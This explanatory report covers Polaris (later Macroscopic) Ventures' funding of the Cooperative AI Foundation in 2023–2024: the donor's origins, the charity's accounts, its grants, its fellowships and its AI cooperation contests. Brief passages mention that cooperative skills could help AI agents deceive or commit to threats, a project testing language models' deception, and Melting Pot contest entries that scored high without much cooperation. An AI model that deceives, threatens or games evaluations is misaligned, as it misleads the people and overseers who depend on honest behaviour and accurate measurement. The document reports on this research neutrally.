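# Polaris Ventures' funding of the Cooperative AI Foundation, 2023–2024

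## The funder, the foundation and the $15 million pledge of 2021

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that funds research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems cooperate with one another and with people. Nearly all of its income in 2023 and 2024 came from one donor, the Swiss nonprofit Polaris Ventures, since renamed Macroscopic Ventures. Polaris publicly pledged $15 million in May 2021, when CAIF was still being planned and had a web page and five prospective trustees. CAIF became a registered charity in December 2022, and its audited accounts are the best record of how much money it received and how it was spent.

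### What cooperative AI studies

An AI system that works well on its own can still produce bad results when it interacts with other AI systems. Suppose two online booksellers each let an AI agent set their prices. The first seller wants to be cheapest, so its agent sets every price 2% below the rival's. The second has better reviews and can charge more because of them, so its agent sets every price 10% above the rival's. Either agent would make money for its owner against a shop with fixed prices. Against each other, they keep raising the price. Each full round multiplies it by 0.98 × 1.10, or 1.078, so after thirty rounds a £20 book costs about £190. Customers go without the book and both sellers lose the sale, even though neither agent has malfunctioned and a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

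Cooperative AI is the study of how to build systems that avoid such failures. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) calls the missing skill "cooperative intelligence". Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* defines this as methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation with other AI systems or humans. The definition is loose, and CAIF acknowledges on its website that the concept needs more work.

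CAIF also acknowledges on its website that the skills its programme promotes could be used to do harm. Understanding others better may help an agent cooperate, but it may also help it deceive, and an agent that can commit to a fair agreement can commit to a threat in the same way. CAIF therefore favours what it calls differential progress, meaning research that advances broadly beneficial skills faster than those that lend themselves to harm.

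### A Swiss association with three names

Polaris Ventures entered the commercial register in Basel on 18 September 2019 as an association called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Its stated purpose, translated from the German text on Moneyhouse, which republishes Swiss register data, is to improve the quality of life of future generations as far as possible, particularly by supporting research into how to avoid technological risks. The fields listed include AI, game theory, moral philosophy, population ethics (which asks how to value the existence and number of future people) and the study of peace and conflict. The association changed its name to Polaris Ventures by amending its statutes on 1 July 2022, and the official gazette published the change on 1 September.

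The second change of name is harder to date, but it probably fell between June 2024 and the end of 2025. This range is inferred from the name used in each of three sources. CAIF's 2023 accounts, which its chair signed on 16 June 2024, use the name Polaris Ventures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) uses Macroscopic Ventures. The last trustee appointment in that report is dated 6 June 2025, so CAIF cannot have finished it before then. *Macroscopic Ventures*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, cites a page that the funder published under the new name in 2025.

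Macroscopic Ventures is the same legal body as Polaris Ventures. OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, another copy of the Swiss register data, lists the identification number that Polaris Ventures had. Its purpose now also allows work on animal welfare. According to the EA Forum entry, the funder concentrates on existential risks from conflict (the area that includes cooperative AI), catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems themselves.

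The revision history of the EA Forum entry contains four estimates that bear on how wealthy the donor was when it made its pledge. The first three are of equity and the last is of assets, so they may not be strictly comparable.

| Date | Reported equity or assets | $15 million as a share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | about $45 million | 33% |
| Late May 2021 | about $350 million, mostly illiquid | 4% |
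| September 2021 | about $550 million, mostly illiquid | 3% |
| July 2022 | about $200 million | 7.5% |

Forum users compiled these figures, which are rough, but the swings are too large to be rounding errors. The estimate rose nearly eightfold in about half a year, then fell by almost two thirds in under a year. An owner cannot quickly sell "illiquid" assets at their stated value. A donor with most of its wealth in such assets has an obvious reason to pay a large pledge in stages, though it is a guess that this was Polaris's motive.

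Part of the money's origin is on record because the Wall Street Journal's bankruptcy service looked into the donor, a Swiss nonprofit, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises the findings. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the nonprofit, was one of the first employees of the trading firm Alameda Research and became chief of staff at its sister company FTX in 2019. FTX let early employees buy its digital token, FTT, for 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of salary in FTT, which Donnelly's lawyer said came to 11.2 million tokens. At Donnelly's request, FTX sent the tokens to the nonprofit as a grant.

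That holding was worth about $11.2 million at the opening price (calculated), twenty times what it had cost. The nonprofit made millions of dollars by selling tokens after trading began, and was still trying to recover assets from a frozen FTX account when the Journal published its report. According to CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, the Journal also reported that most of the nonprofit's wealth came from this one transfer. The Journal attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Donnelly's lawyer replied that the tokens had belonged to Donnelly, not FTX, the Brazilian site CriptoFácil reports.

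These summaries do not break down the holdings behind the later estimates of $350 million and $550 million. By the end, at least, the funder also held assets other than tokens. The EA Forum entry lists the first two major funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic among the funder's past investments, without amounts.

The funder has since begun giving much more. The same entry puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million, and Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs site, mentions up to $100 million a year in grants and investments combined. In autumn 2026 the funder was backing a call for proposals, worth about $10 million, on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, according to the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

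### The pledge and the first grants

A commentary in *Nature* introduced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) to the public on 4 May 2021. An archived CAIF page refers to the commentary and describes CAIF as a "forthcoming charitable entity" with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In a three-sentence statement on the same page, the funder confirmed the sum, described itself as a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations, and endorsed CAIF's mission of making advanced AI more cooperative for the benefit of all humanity. The statement did not include a timetable or conditions.

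The page named five prospective trustees, and all five went on to form the founding board:

- Allan Dafoe, who became chair, is president of the Centre for the Governance of AI and a researcher at Google DeepMind.
- Eric Horvitz is chief scientific officer of Microsoft.
- Gillian Hadfield is a professor of government and policy at Johns Hopkins University.
- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic.
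- Ruairi Donnelly came from the funder itself.

These are their current or recent positions, which may differ from those they held in 2021. CAIF's trustees are volunteers, and the five founding trustees still made up the whole board at the end of 2023.

The $15 million was a promise of future payments, and CAIF's later accounts describe the yearly payments as part of a four-year commitment. The EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry says CAIF started with a $15 million grant and an "endowment", a word CAIF's website also uses. An endowment is normally capital that an organisation holds and draws on to fund itself. CAIF held no such capital, and its total funds on 30 June 2022, more than a year after the announcement, were £126,704.

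The first spending under CAIF's name came before CAIF was ready to take applications. In an undated notice, *Announcements*, CAIF promised $500,000 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The lab, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, works on game theory for advanced autonomous agents. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and most of it is about people or firms. The lab aims to find foundations that suit AI agents, with cooperation between them as the main goal.

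The same notice mentions another $3 million for the lab from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The EA Forum's older wiki entry, *Polaris Ventures*, dates that commitment to September 2021 and lists it separately from the $15 million. Of the combined $3.5 million for Carnegie Mellon, CAIF's share was $500,000, and its donor committed the rest directly.

CAIF also announced $200,000 to support the work of Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was about to join Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at the University of Oxford. Schroeder de Witt worked mainly on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, so the best action for each keeps changing as the others learn. CAIF told other researchers that it could not yet accept applications, except for small grants in urgent or exceptional cases.

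### A registered charity and its accounts

The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* page records that CAIF registered as a charitable company on 12 December 2022. It is a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders and pays no dividends. The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales, and those of CAIF's size must file full annual accounts with it, which anyone can read. CAIF is small enough that company law alone would not require an audit, but the Charities Act 2011 does. The Swiss register data on the donor cover its name, purpose and signatories but not its income or grants, so CAIF's filings show far more of this relationship than any Swiss source does.

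*Core funding* is money for an organisation's general work, which it may divide between grants, staff and events. The closest category in British charity accounts is *unrestricted funds*, which trustees may spend on any of the charity's purposes. A donation given only for a summer school, by contrast, creates a restricted fund. CAIF recorded all its donations for 2022 and 2023 as unrestricted, so this report calls its donor's money core funding. *Reserves* are the money a charity is free to spend after subtracting what it owes from what it owns.

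CAIF's 2023 accounts use *accrual accounting*. CAIF records income once it is entitled to the money, is likely to receive it and can measure the amount, which may be months before the bank transfer. It records the whole of a grant to researchers as spending when it makes the offer, unless the offer has conditions that the recipient has yet to meet. If CAIF promised a university £100,000 in December, payable over two years without conditions, all £100,000 would count as that year's spending, even though the cash was still in CAIF's account.

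This rule makes the first grants somewhat puzzling. The accounts that the Cooperative AI Foundation (2022) filed for the end of 2022 show £241,779 of grants in the year to June 2022 and £12,750 in the next six months. The announced grants to Carnegie Mellon and for Schroeder de Witt's work total $700,000, or about £520,000 at $1.35 to the pound (calculated). Perhaps CAIF attached conditions and recorded the money in stages, or perhaps the donor paid part of it directly before CAIF was a charity. The tables in the accounts do not name the recipients, so they do not show which explanation, if either, is correct.

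The same accounts contain the clearest example of the gap between income and cash. In 2022 CAIF moved the end of its financial year from June to December, which created a six-month accounting period. In those six months it had an average of three employees, recorded income of £2,423,943, all but £4 of it from grants, and spent only £91,509. The balance sheet shows that CAIF did not have the resulting surplus of more than £2 million in the bank.

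| CAIF's position on 31 December 2022 | £ |
|---|---|
| Cash at bank | 201,436 |
| Debtors (money still to arrive, and prepayments) | 2,263,484 |
| Computer equipment | 778 |
| Less creditors (money CAIF owed) | −6,560 |
| Total funds | 2,459,138 |

Almost all of CAIF's assets at that point were debtors, meaning claims on others. Of these, £2,263,433 is listed as "prepayments and accrued income". Prepayments are bills that CAIF had paid early, and accrued income is money it was due but had not yet received. The accounts do not separate the two, but CAIF spent only £91,509 in half a year, so it cannot have prepaid much, and nearly all of the £2,263,433 must be accrued income. On that assumption, only about £161,000 of the £2.42 million reached CAIF's bank account during the period (calculated from the change in prepayments and accrued income).

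The tables for 2022 do not name the donor either, but the pledge and the following year's accounts, which do name Polaris Ventures, suggest that most of the money came from it. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* page can also mislead, because it shows the £2.42 million in a column headed 31 December 2022, next to columns that cover full years. By the end of 2023 CAIF's debtors had shrunk to £15,429. It had evidently received the missing £2.26 million during that year, for which it also recorded a new instalment.

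## 2023: £1.95 million received and a rapid rise in grants

Polaris Ventures' instalment for 2023 was £1,948,409, about 99% (calculated) of CAIF's income of £1,970,726 that year. The rest was £21,393 of funding for events and £924 of investment income. In its 2023 accounts, CAIF puts the four-year commitment at £8.95 million. CAIF's grants rose from £12,750 in the last six months of 2022 to £1.81 million in 2023.

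### How CAIF spent the money

More than three quarters of CAIF's spending in 2023 went on grants.

| Spending in 2023 | £ | Share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 1,811,577 | 77% |
| Staff | 165,473 | 7% |
| Events | 148,313 | 6% |
| Grantmaking costs | 40,985 | 2% |
| Support costs | 178,909 | 8% |
| Total | 2,345,257 | 100% |

The Charity Commission's register shows a slightly lower figure for grants, £1.80 million, because it includes only grants to institutions, not the £10,000 that CAIF gave to an individual.

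The largest support cost was a currency loss of £75,637. The donor made its pledge in dollars and CAIF promises most of its grants in dollars, but CAIF keeps its accounts in pounds. The pound rose against the dollar during 2023, so any dollars CAIF held or was waiting for were worth less in pounds by December. CAIF began the year with about £2.26 million still to arrive. If that money was in dollars, a 3.3% fall in its sterling value would account for the whole loss (calculated). The loss probably had little effect on CAIF's work, since dollars set aside for dollar grants pay for the same research whatever the exchange rate. Without the currency loss, support costs were £103,272 (calculated), nearly half of which was legal and professional fees.

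### The nine recipients

The amounts below come from the accounts, and the researchers' names and topics come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants, last updated in December 2024.

| Recipient | £ | Lead researchers | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | 392,695 | Tobias Gerstenberg, Dorsa Sadigh | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 308,855 | Vincent Conitzer | Game theory for advanced AI agents |
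| Harvard College | 293,158 | Ariel Procaccia; Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes | Combining people's preferences; commitments that promote cooperation |
| Cornell University | 194,277 | Joseph Halpern | Defining intention, including shared intention |
| University of California (Berkeley) | 176,713 | Sergey Levine | Cooperation and negotiation in language models |
| University of Washington | 176,713 | Natasha Jaques | Joint project with Berkeley |
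| University of Bonn | 149,122 | Wolfram Barfuss | When learning agents cooperate spontaneously |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 110,044 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | The Melting Pot contest |
| Akbir Khan | 10,000 | Akbir Khan, University College London | Influencing how opponents learn |

CAIF had aimed to award $1.18 million. It recorded £1,811,577 in grants, or about $2.31 million, almost twice the target. This conversion uses the exchange rate of about $1.273 to the pound implied by the Stanford grant, which appears as $500,000 on the list and £392,695 in the accounts.

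Part of the excess came from a $500,000 award to Carnegie Mellon that CAIF announced in 2021. CAIF recorded £308,855 (about $393,000) for the university in 2023. Without that entry, the year's grants total about $1.91 million, still 62% above the target (calculated).

The Carnegie Mellon entry also helps to explain why CAIF's earliest accounts show less than it had announced. CAIF recorded £241,779 of grants in the year to June 2022 and lists the Oxford grant at £166,370. That leaves £75,409, or about $102,000 at $1.35 to the pound. Adding the $393,000 recorded in 2023 gives about $495,000, close to the full $500,000 Carnegie Mellon award, so CAIF probably recorded that award in stages.

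The Cornell figure is harder to explain. It is almost exactly twice the $123,682 on CAIF's list, perhaps because the list gives only one year of a two-year grant.

### What the research grants paid for

Stanford's grant was for a study of how people decide whether one agent has helped or hindered another. The hypothesis was that people consider both the difference the agent made and what its actions reveal about its intentions. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, reports three experiments that tested this idea with 450 participants in total. The paper's link to the grant is inferred from their shared topic and researcher.

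Participants watched animations in which a red agent tried to reach a star before time ran out. A blue agent, which could move a box once, tried to help or hinder it. In two scenarios, red reached the star and participants were about equally confident that blue had meant to help. They held blue more responsible when red would have failed without it than when red would have succeeded anyway. Likewise, they blamed blue more for blocking red's path if red would otherwise have reached the star. Wu and colleagues best predicted these judgments with a model that combined blue's likely intention with what would probably have happened without blue. The results support the grant's hypothesis, but only for simple animated puzzles, and people may judge a capable AI assistant differently.

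The money granted to Harvard funded two projects. For one, Gerstgrasser and Parkes received $140,000 to study situations in which one agent, such as a market designer, commits to a strategy before the others choose theirs. They aimed to find commitments that lead the other agents to cooperate.

Procaccia received $233,264 to work out how an AI system should act for a group whose members want different things. One obvious method, adding up everyone's scores for each plan and choosing the highest total, gives a result that depends on the scale each person uses. Suppose Ann gives plan A 10 points and plan B 4, while Ben gives them 2 and 9. Plan B wins by 13 to 12. If all of Ann's scores double, plan A wins by 22 to 17, although her preferences haven't changed.

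*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), which has the same title and lead researcher as the grant, avoids this problem by using rankings, as in an election. Ranking is difficult because there are so many policies. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, so four possible actions in each of ten situations already give more than a million policies (calculated as 4¹⁰). Alamdari and colleagues therefore describe each policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation. All the possible policies then form a geometric shape, and a policy's rank for one person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less.

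This let them adapt several voting rules and standards of fairness. Under one standard, 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% or so of the alternatives to it. Some of the voting rules were hard to compute, and one fairness standard gave especially appealing results in the experiments. The grant was also meant to fund work on Nash welfare, which multiplies people's scores together. The paper criticizes that approach because changes to one person's scale can still alter the outcome.

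CAIF's money helped to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk given that December, Conitzer (2023) described the lab's concern as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". The phrase alludes to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each pursuing their own interest. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, Conitzer argues that designers could avoid some of these tragedies by making agents fundamentally unlike people. For example, a program can show what it will do by letting another program read its code before they interact. The drawback is that many familiar intuitions about games and decisions no longer apply. CAIF credits the lab with workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme as well as research. Since the donor committed another $3 million to the lab directly,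 CAIF's grant can account for only a small part of this work.

The Bonn project looked for conditions in which agents learn to cooperate without their designer intending it. It used public good games, in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common pot but each player does better by holding back. Climate negotiations have a similar structure. As of December 2024, a paper from the project, *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, was forthcoming in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

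Judging by CAIF's descriptions, only the joint project at Washington and Berkeley focused on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its researchers planned to test how these models negotiate, deceive and reason about morality in conversation with people.

### The Melting Pot contest

The MIT grant supported a public contest that CAIF ran with MIT and Google DeepMind at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2023. According to CAIF's list, 117 teams made 672 submissions and competed for a $10,000 prize pool.

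The contest used Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for testing how AI agents behave towards others. Each test puts the submitted agents into a world with a fixed map and rules, together with a group of ready-made agents. Entrants may know the world in advance, but the ready-made agents are unfamiliar to the submitted ones. The tests are designed this way because, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), agents can become so attuned to one another's behaviour that their apparent progress disappears when they are placed with new agents. The score is the submitted agents' average reward, scaled so that the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 1. An entry that beats every baseline scores above 1.

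A high score was a poor guide to cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the final round, which used 51 scenarios the organisers had held back. They estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from how its scores varied with the scenarios' demands. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. According to the organisers, the winner had used hand-written rules tailored to specific worlds.

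The analysis depends on labels for what each scenario demands, which Tešić and colleagues recommend refining. They count 23 teams where CAIF counts 117, perhaps because they include only those that reached the final evaluation. CAIF wanted a benchmark for cooperative intelligence, but the contest seems to have rewarded its top entries partly for something else, though the results do not prove that any team set out to exploit the scoring. Some of the criticism came from insiders, as researchers at MIT and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper.

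### Events, staff and a new grant process

CAIF also used the donor's money to bring researchers together. In April, CAIF and the Collective Intelligence Project held a workshop on AI for institutions. Around 25 people from universities and companies attended, and the workshop led to a website of proposals for further projects. About 30 leading researchers met at a retreat in July to discuss priorities for the field. About 50 people early in their careers learned the field's basics at a summer school, and CAIF put the lectures online.

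CAIF judged its success in 2023 mainly by whether it had completed what it had planned, and it surveyed participants after events. These measures are sensible for a new charity, but they cannot show whether the events changed anyone's research.

In 2023, CAIF advised on preparations for the British government's November AI Safety Summit and held talks with the government's AI safety taskforce, now the AI Security Institute. Those talks preceded *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report that CAIF's researchers organised. Some of the report's case studies came from a hackathon that CAIF ran with Apart Research in 2023.

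CAIF had an average of five employees that year, up from three in late 2022, and none earned more than £60,000. Its chief operating officer left in May. CAIF then restructured its leadership under two joint heads. Lewis Hammond, who had been acting executive director, became research director, and a new managing director started in November. CAIF also hired a people and operations manager and a programme manager, but put a planned fellowship programme on hold.

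At the end of 2023, CAIF opened its first call for proposals under a new grant process, which planned four calls a year. Staff, outside experts and a grantmaking committee reviewed applications in time for the trustees' meetings. The trustees made the final decision on grants above £200,000, and the two executives decided on smaller ones. CAIF made its 2023 grants before this process was running, and made the first awards under it in 2024.

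### Why cash rose in a year with a deficit

CAIF spent £374,531 more than its income in 2023, yet its cash rose from £201,436 to £3,605,905. The accounts reconcile the deficit with the increase in cash as follows, with the smallest items combined.

| Change during 2023 | £ |
|---|---|
| Deficit | −374,531 |
| Fall in debtors (mostly earlier income that now arrived) | +2,248,055 |
| Rise in creditors (sums CAIF owed) | +1,532,721 |
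| Depreciation, less purchases of equipment | −1,776 |
| Rise in cash | +3,404,469 |

The largest item is the 2022 income that arrived late. The new instalment must also have arrived during the year, because CAIF was owed almost nothing at the end of December. Polaris therefore seems to have paid CAIF about £4.2 million in 2023, more than twice the income CAIF recorded from Polaris for the year (inferred).

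Almost all of the rise in creditors is in "accruals and deferred income", which went from £5,400 to £1,525,436. Accruals are costs that CAIF had recorded but not yet paid. Deferred income is money that CAIF received before it was entitled to it, such as an early payment towards the next instalment. Most of the total was probably promised grants, but the accounts do not itemise it.

The evidence for that inference is good. CAIF spent only £533,680 on everything other than grants, so even if it had paid none of those bills, about £1 million would remain unexplained (calculated). The exchange rates also support it. CAIF converts foreign debts at the rate on the last day of the year, and its entries for Stanford, Harvard, Washington and Berkeley, which total £1.04 million, all imply $1.273 to the pound, roughly the rate at the end of 2023. The MIT grant, for a contest that was already over, implies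 about $1.219. CAIF's 2024 accounts still show £1,259,245 in the same line, as one would expect if universities receive their grants over several years.

If the whole line was unpaid grants from 2023, CAIF had paid out only about £286,000 of that year's awards by the end of December (calculated). Its net assets were £2,084,607, far more than its reserves policy required.

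## 2024: $3.0 million received and fewer research grants

Macroscopic Ventures, the new name of Polaris Ventures, gave CAIF $3.0 million for 2024. CAIF recorded this as £2,360,012, or about $1.271 to the pound (calculated). In pounds, this was 21% more than the 2023 instalment and 99.7% of CAIF's income of £2,368,177 (both calculated). Debtors were only £41,388 at year-end, so the money must have arrived by then.

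CAIF therefore had more to spend, but the new grants it promised to researchers fell by 43%, while its staff costs more than doubled.

### How the spending changed

The figures below come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 accounts.

| Spending | 2023 (£) | 2024 (£) | Change (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 1,811,577 | 1,028,238 | −43% |
| Staff | 165,473 | 381,545 | +131% |
| Events | 148,313 | 249,931 | +69% |
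| Grantmaking costs | 40,985 | 2,730 | −93% |
| Consulting | 0 | 49,637 | n/a |
| Support costs | 178,909 | 19,806 | −89% |
| Total | 2,345,257 | 1,731,887 | −26% |

Grants made up 77% of spending in 2023 and 59% in 2024 (calculated). Exchange rates distort the support costs, which include CAIF's currency loss in 2023 and its gain of £38,918 in 2024. Without these, support costs fell from £103,272 to £58,724, and grants' share of spending fell from 80% to 58% (calculated).

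Even the smaller fall in support costs may be partly a change of label. Legal and professional fees fell from £49,818 to £749 in the year that consulting first appeared among the direct costs, at £49,637. If CAIF moved similar bills from one line to the other, its overheads hardly changed. The consulting line may instead cover the outside reviewers CAIF hired for its grant process, but the accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

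Staff costs likely rose because 2024 was the managing director's first full year and CAIF hired a grants and events officer and a policy and partnerships manager. The average number of employees rose only from five to six, but one employee earned between £90,000 and £100,000, whereas nobody had earned more than £60,000 in 2023. CAIF does not explain why pension contributions rose from £8,006 to £44,281.

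The fall in grants was in new commitments, and CAIF probably paid researchers more cash in 2024 than in 2023. If the accruals and deferred income in its accounts were all unpaid grants, CAIF paid out about £1.29 million in 2024 and about £286,000 in 2023 (calculated).

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) intended to spend on more than grants. Its 2024 strategy was to try a broad range of activities, learn which ones worked, and then make "bolder bets" on the most promising. It also wanted AI companies and governments to pay more attention to the field, which depends more on staff than on grants. But CAIF had not planned for grants to fall as far as they did.

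### Three grants from 350 applications

CAIF's new grant process had four deadlines, from January to October 2024. CAIF received a little over 350 applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000. It asked for revisions to two more, worth about £170,000. Even if both succeeded, CAIF would have funded about one application in seventy (calculated).

In its 2023 accounts, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research funding in 2024, "depending on the availability of high quality proposals". That maximum also covered fellowships and small grants, so it is best compared with all the grants CAIF recorded, which totalled £1,028,238, or 65% of the maximum. The three research grants alone come to 42%. The unused £542,000 or so accounts for most of CAIF's 2024 surplus of £636,290 (all calculated).

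In CAIF's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, published in December 2024, associate director Cecilia Elena Tilli wrote that a large majority of the proposals were out of scope and that many of the others did not fit CAIF's priorities. CAIF had deliberately defined the scope as broadly as it could, and Tilli blamed CAIF for failing to explain what cooperative AI is and which work it most wanted to fund. CAIF funded three proposals, one after a revision and the other two with conditions.

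The process also took a lot of time. Staff moved a proposal forward whenever they had doubts about rejecting it, so reviewers spent hours on applications that had little chance. CAIF also sent detailed feedback to many unsuccessful applicants, and some took it as encouragement to resubmit proposals that CAIF was very unlikely to fund in any form. Several applicants whom CAIF had actually encouraged to resubmit did not do so.

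CAIF had to hire contractors for the first round of reviews. Its grantmaking committee consisted of senior researchers from outside CAIF, and it had to find substitutes when they were unavailable. These researchers had most of the influence over decisions, but CAIF's grants were not their main job and the committee's membership kept changing. This made it hard for CAIF to learn from earlier rounds or hold anyone accountable for the choices.

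### Why CAIF funded so little

Unclear guidance explains the many unsuitable applications better than the shortage of good ones. A narrower call would have saved many researchers from wasting their time, but anyone with a strong proposal on cooperation between AI agents could already apply under the broad call. Some may not have known about the call, since CAIF did little outreach, or may not have thought of their work as cooperative AI.

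CAIF's standards also mattered. It had more than half a million pounds left to award but kept the money rather than fund proposals it thought too weak, which is consistent with the condition it had attached to its plan. Nobody outside CAIF can tell whether its standards were too high without seeing the rejected proposals.

The most important cause was probably a shortage of suitable proposals, although the evidence for this comes from CAIF alone. The field is small, and CAIF had funded several of its established researchers the year before. There was no shortage of interest among students. CAIF judged 30% of the applications for its new PhD fellowship relevant and of high quality, or about 45 out of 150 (calculated). The comparison is loose, because a student's proposal does not have to meet the same standard as a plan for a £250,000 project, but it suggests that CAIF lacked researchers ready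 to lead large projects on the topics it cared about.

For 2025, CAIF replaced its broad scope with a list of research areas and required each applicant to choose at least one. It gave priority to how to evaluate the capabilities that matter for cooperation and how to evaluate AI systems' propensities (what they tend to do, as opposed to what they can do). Applicants would first send a short pre-proposal, and CAIF would invite only the best to write a full one. Reviewers would comment while applicants could still make changes. To make room for this, CAIF cut the number of rounds from four a year to two. It also added an early-career track, with grants of up to £100,000 for projects of up to a year done mainly by one person.

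CAIF's own staff would now make the recommendations, and outside advisers would check them. Staff would also reject weak proposals sooner, which CAIF expected to save about 40% of the effort in the early stages. This raised the risk of rejecting a good proposal, which seems odd for a funder that is short of them. Tilli argued that exceptional proposals are easy to spot, and that reviewers could use the time they saved to improve promising but flawed ones. The 2024 results partly support this argument, since all three winning proposals had needed changes or conditions.

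The new process had mixed early results. By July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had made at least seven grants dated that year, more than twice as many as the old process produced in all of 2024 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). But the three whose amounts it had published were all much smaller than the 2024 grants, and CAIF does not say how many of the 2025 grants came through the open call. The second round may also never have taken place. *Research Grants 2025* described the January deadline as the first of the year, but in 2026 CAIF's website still listed 18 January 2025 as the deadline for research grants.

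### Who received the money

The accounts list eight kinds of grant for 2024.

| Recipient or purpose | £ |
|---|---|
| PhD fellowships | 278,142 |
| University of Michigan | 276,001 |
| University of Washington | 233,416 |
| Harvard University | 169,401 |
| MATS Research | 54,544 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | 14,533 |
| MLChallenges | 1,495 |
| Conference attendance | 706 |
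| Total | 1,028,238 |

The three universities' grants add up to £678,818, £21,818 more than the £657,000 CAIF reports for its three successful proposals. CAIF does not explain the difference, which is probably due to exchange rates. The three grants total $854,705 on CAIF's website, which implies a rate of about $1.26 to the pound for the entries in the accounts and about $1.30 for the £657,000 figure. CAIF may have converted the same dollar awards on different dates (inferred).

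New grants to universities fell by 62% (calculated) from £1.80 million in 2023. Only one of the 2023 projects focused on large language models, but all three of the 2024 projects planned to use or study them.

At Michigan, Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman are developing standard ways to measure how cooperative an AI agent is. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants, their measures concentrate on outcomes. An agent may care about the people it works with and still be bad at helping them. For example, a scheduling assistant that tries to share a laboratory fairly between two colleagues is of little use if it keeps booking them both for the same hour. The measures therefore cover how competent and creative agents are at improving other people's welfare, as well as how much they value it.

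Max Kleiman-Weiner's project at the University of Washington studies how self-interested agents develop norms of cooperation and how much communication helps. Its test environments include GovSim, which places language models in a simulated tragedy of the commons.

The Harvard grant, led by Finale Doshi-Velez, has the most practical aim of the three: to help people who negotiate during humanitarian crises. The researchers plan to use language models to pull important facts from messy case files and reinforcement learning to suggest how to build coalitions over several rounds of talks. They intend to test the method first with ordinary users in invented scenarios, then with frontline negotiators.

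CAIF lists a $150,974 grant to New York University, dated 2024–2025, that does not appear in the 2024 accounts. The grant may be one of the two proposals that CAIF sent back for revision (inferred).

CAIF also paid for places on training programmes run by MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety, and PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. CAIF's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* reports $34,147 for two MATS scholars, one of whom developed a way to measure how much power a language model agent has over its environment. The £54,544 in the accounts is worth about twice that, perhaps because $34,147 was the cost per scholar.

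### The PhD fellowship

In the autumn of 2024 CAIF launched the fellowship programme it had put on hold the year before. In its call for applications, *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*, it offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition fees to students at any accredited university in the world. Of the 16 fellows CAIF chose, eight received full funding as "scholars" and eight became "affiliates", who receive other benefits.

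The £278,142 in the accounts is £34,768 per scholar, or about $44,000 at $1.26 to the pound (calculated). That is roughly the cost of one year, so CAIF will probably record the cost of later years as it falls due.

CAIF's accounts put the number of applications at 150, but its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177. The higher figure fits better with *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, which reports 240 applications for the second year, an increase of 35%, implying about 178 for the first. Perhaps the accounts exclude 27 applications that were incomplete or ineligible.

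At least six of the 16 fellows were already working with supervisors whose research CAIF has funded (counted from their biographies), and another was a research engineer at CAIF. The fellowship therefore supported some people who were already in the field, as well as bringing in new ones. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and outside experts helped to assess the applications. CAIF does not say which fellows received money.

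### The Concordia contest

CAIF ran another contest at NeurIPS in December 2024, this time for agents built on language models. Google DeepMind co-sponsored it and gave entrants $33,000 of computing support. The contest used Concordia, software in which a language model acts as the game master of a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent describes an action in words, and the game master determines the result.

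*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the five simulated worlds. In one, workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss raises everyone's wages, but each worker would prefer to earn a day's pay while the others strike. The other four involve haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends, competing on a reality show, and forming an alliance between two villages.

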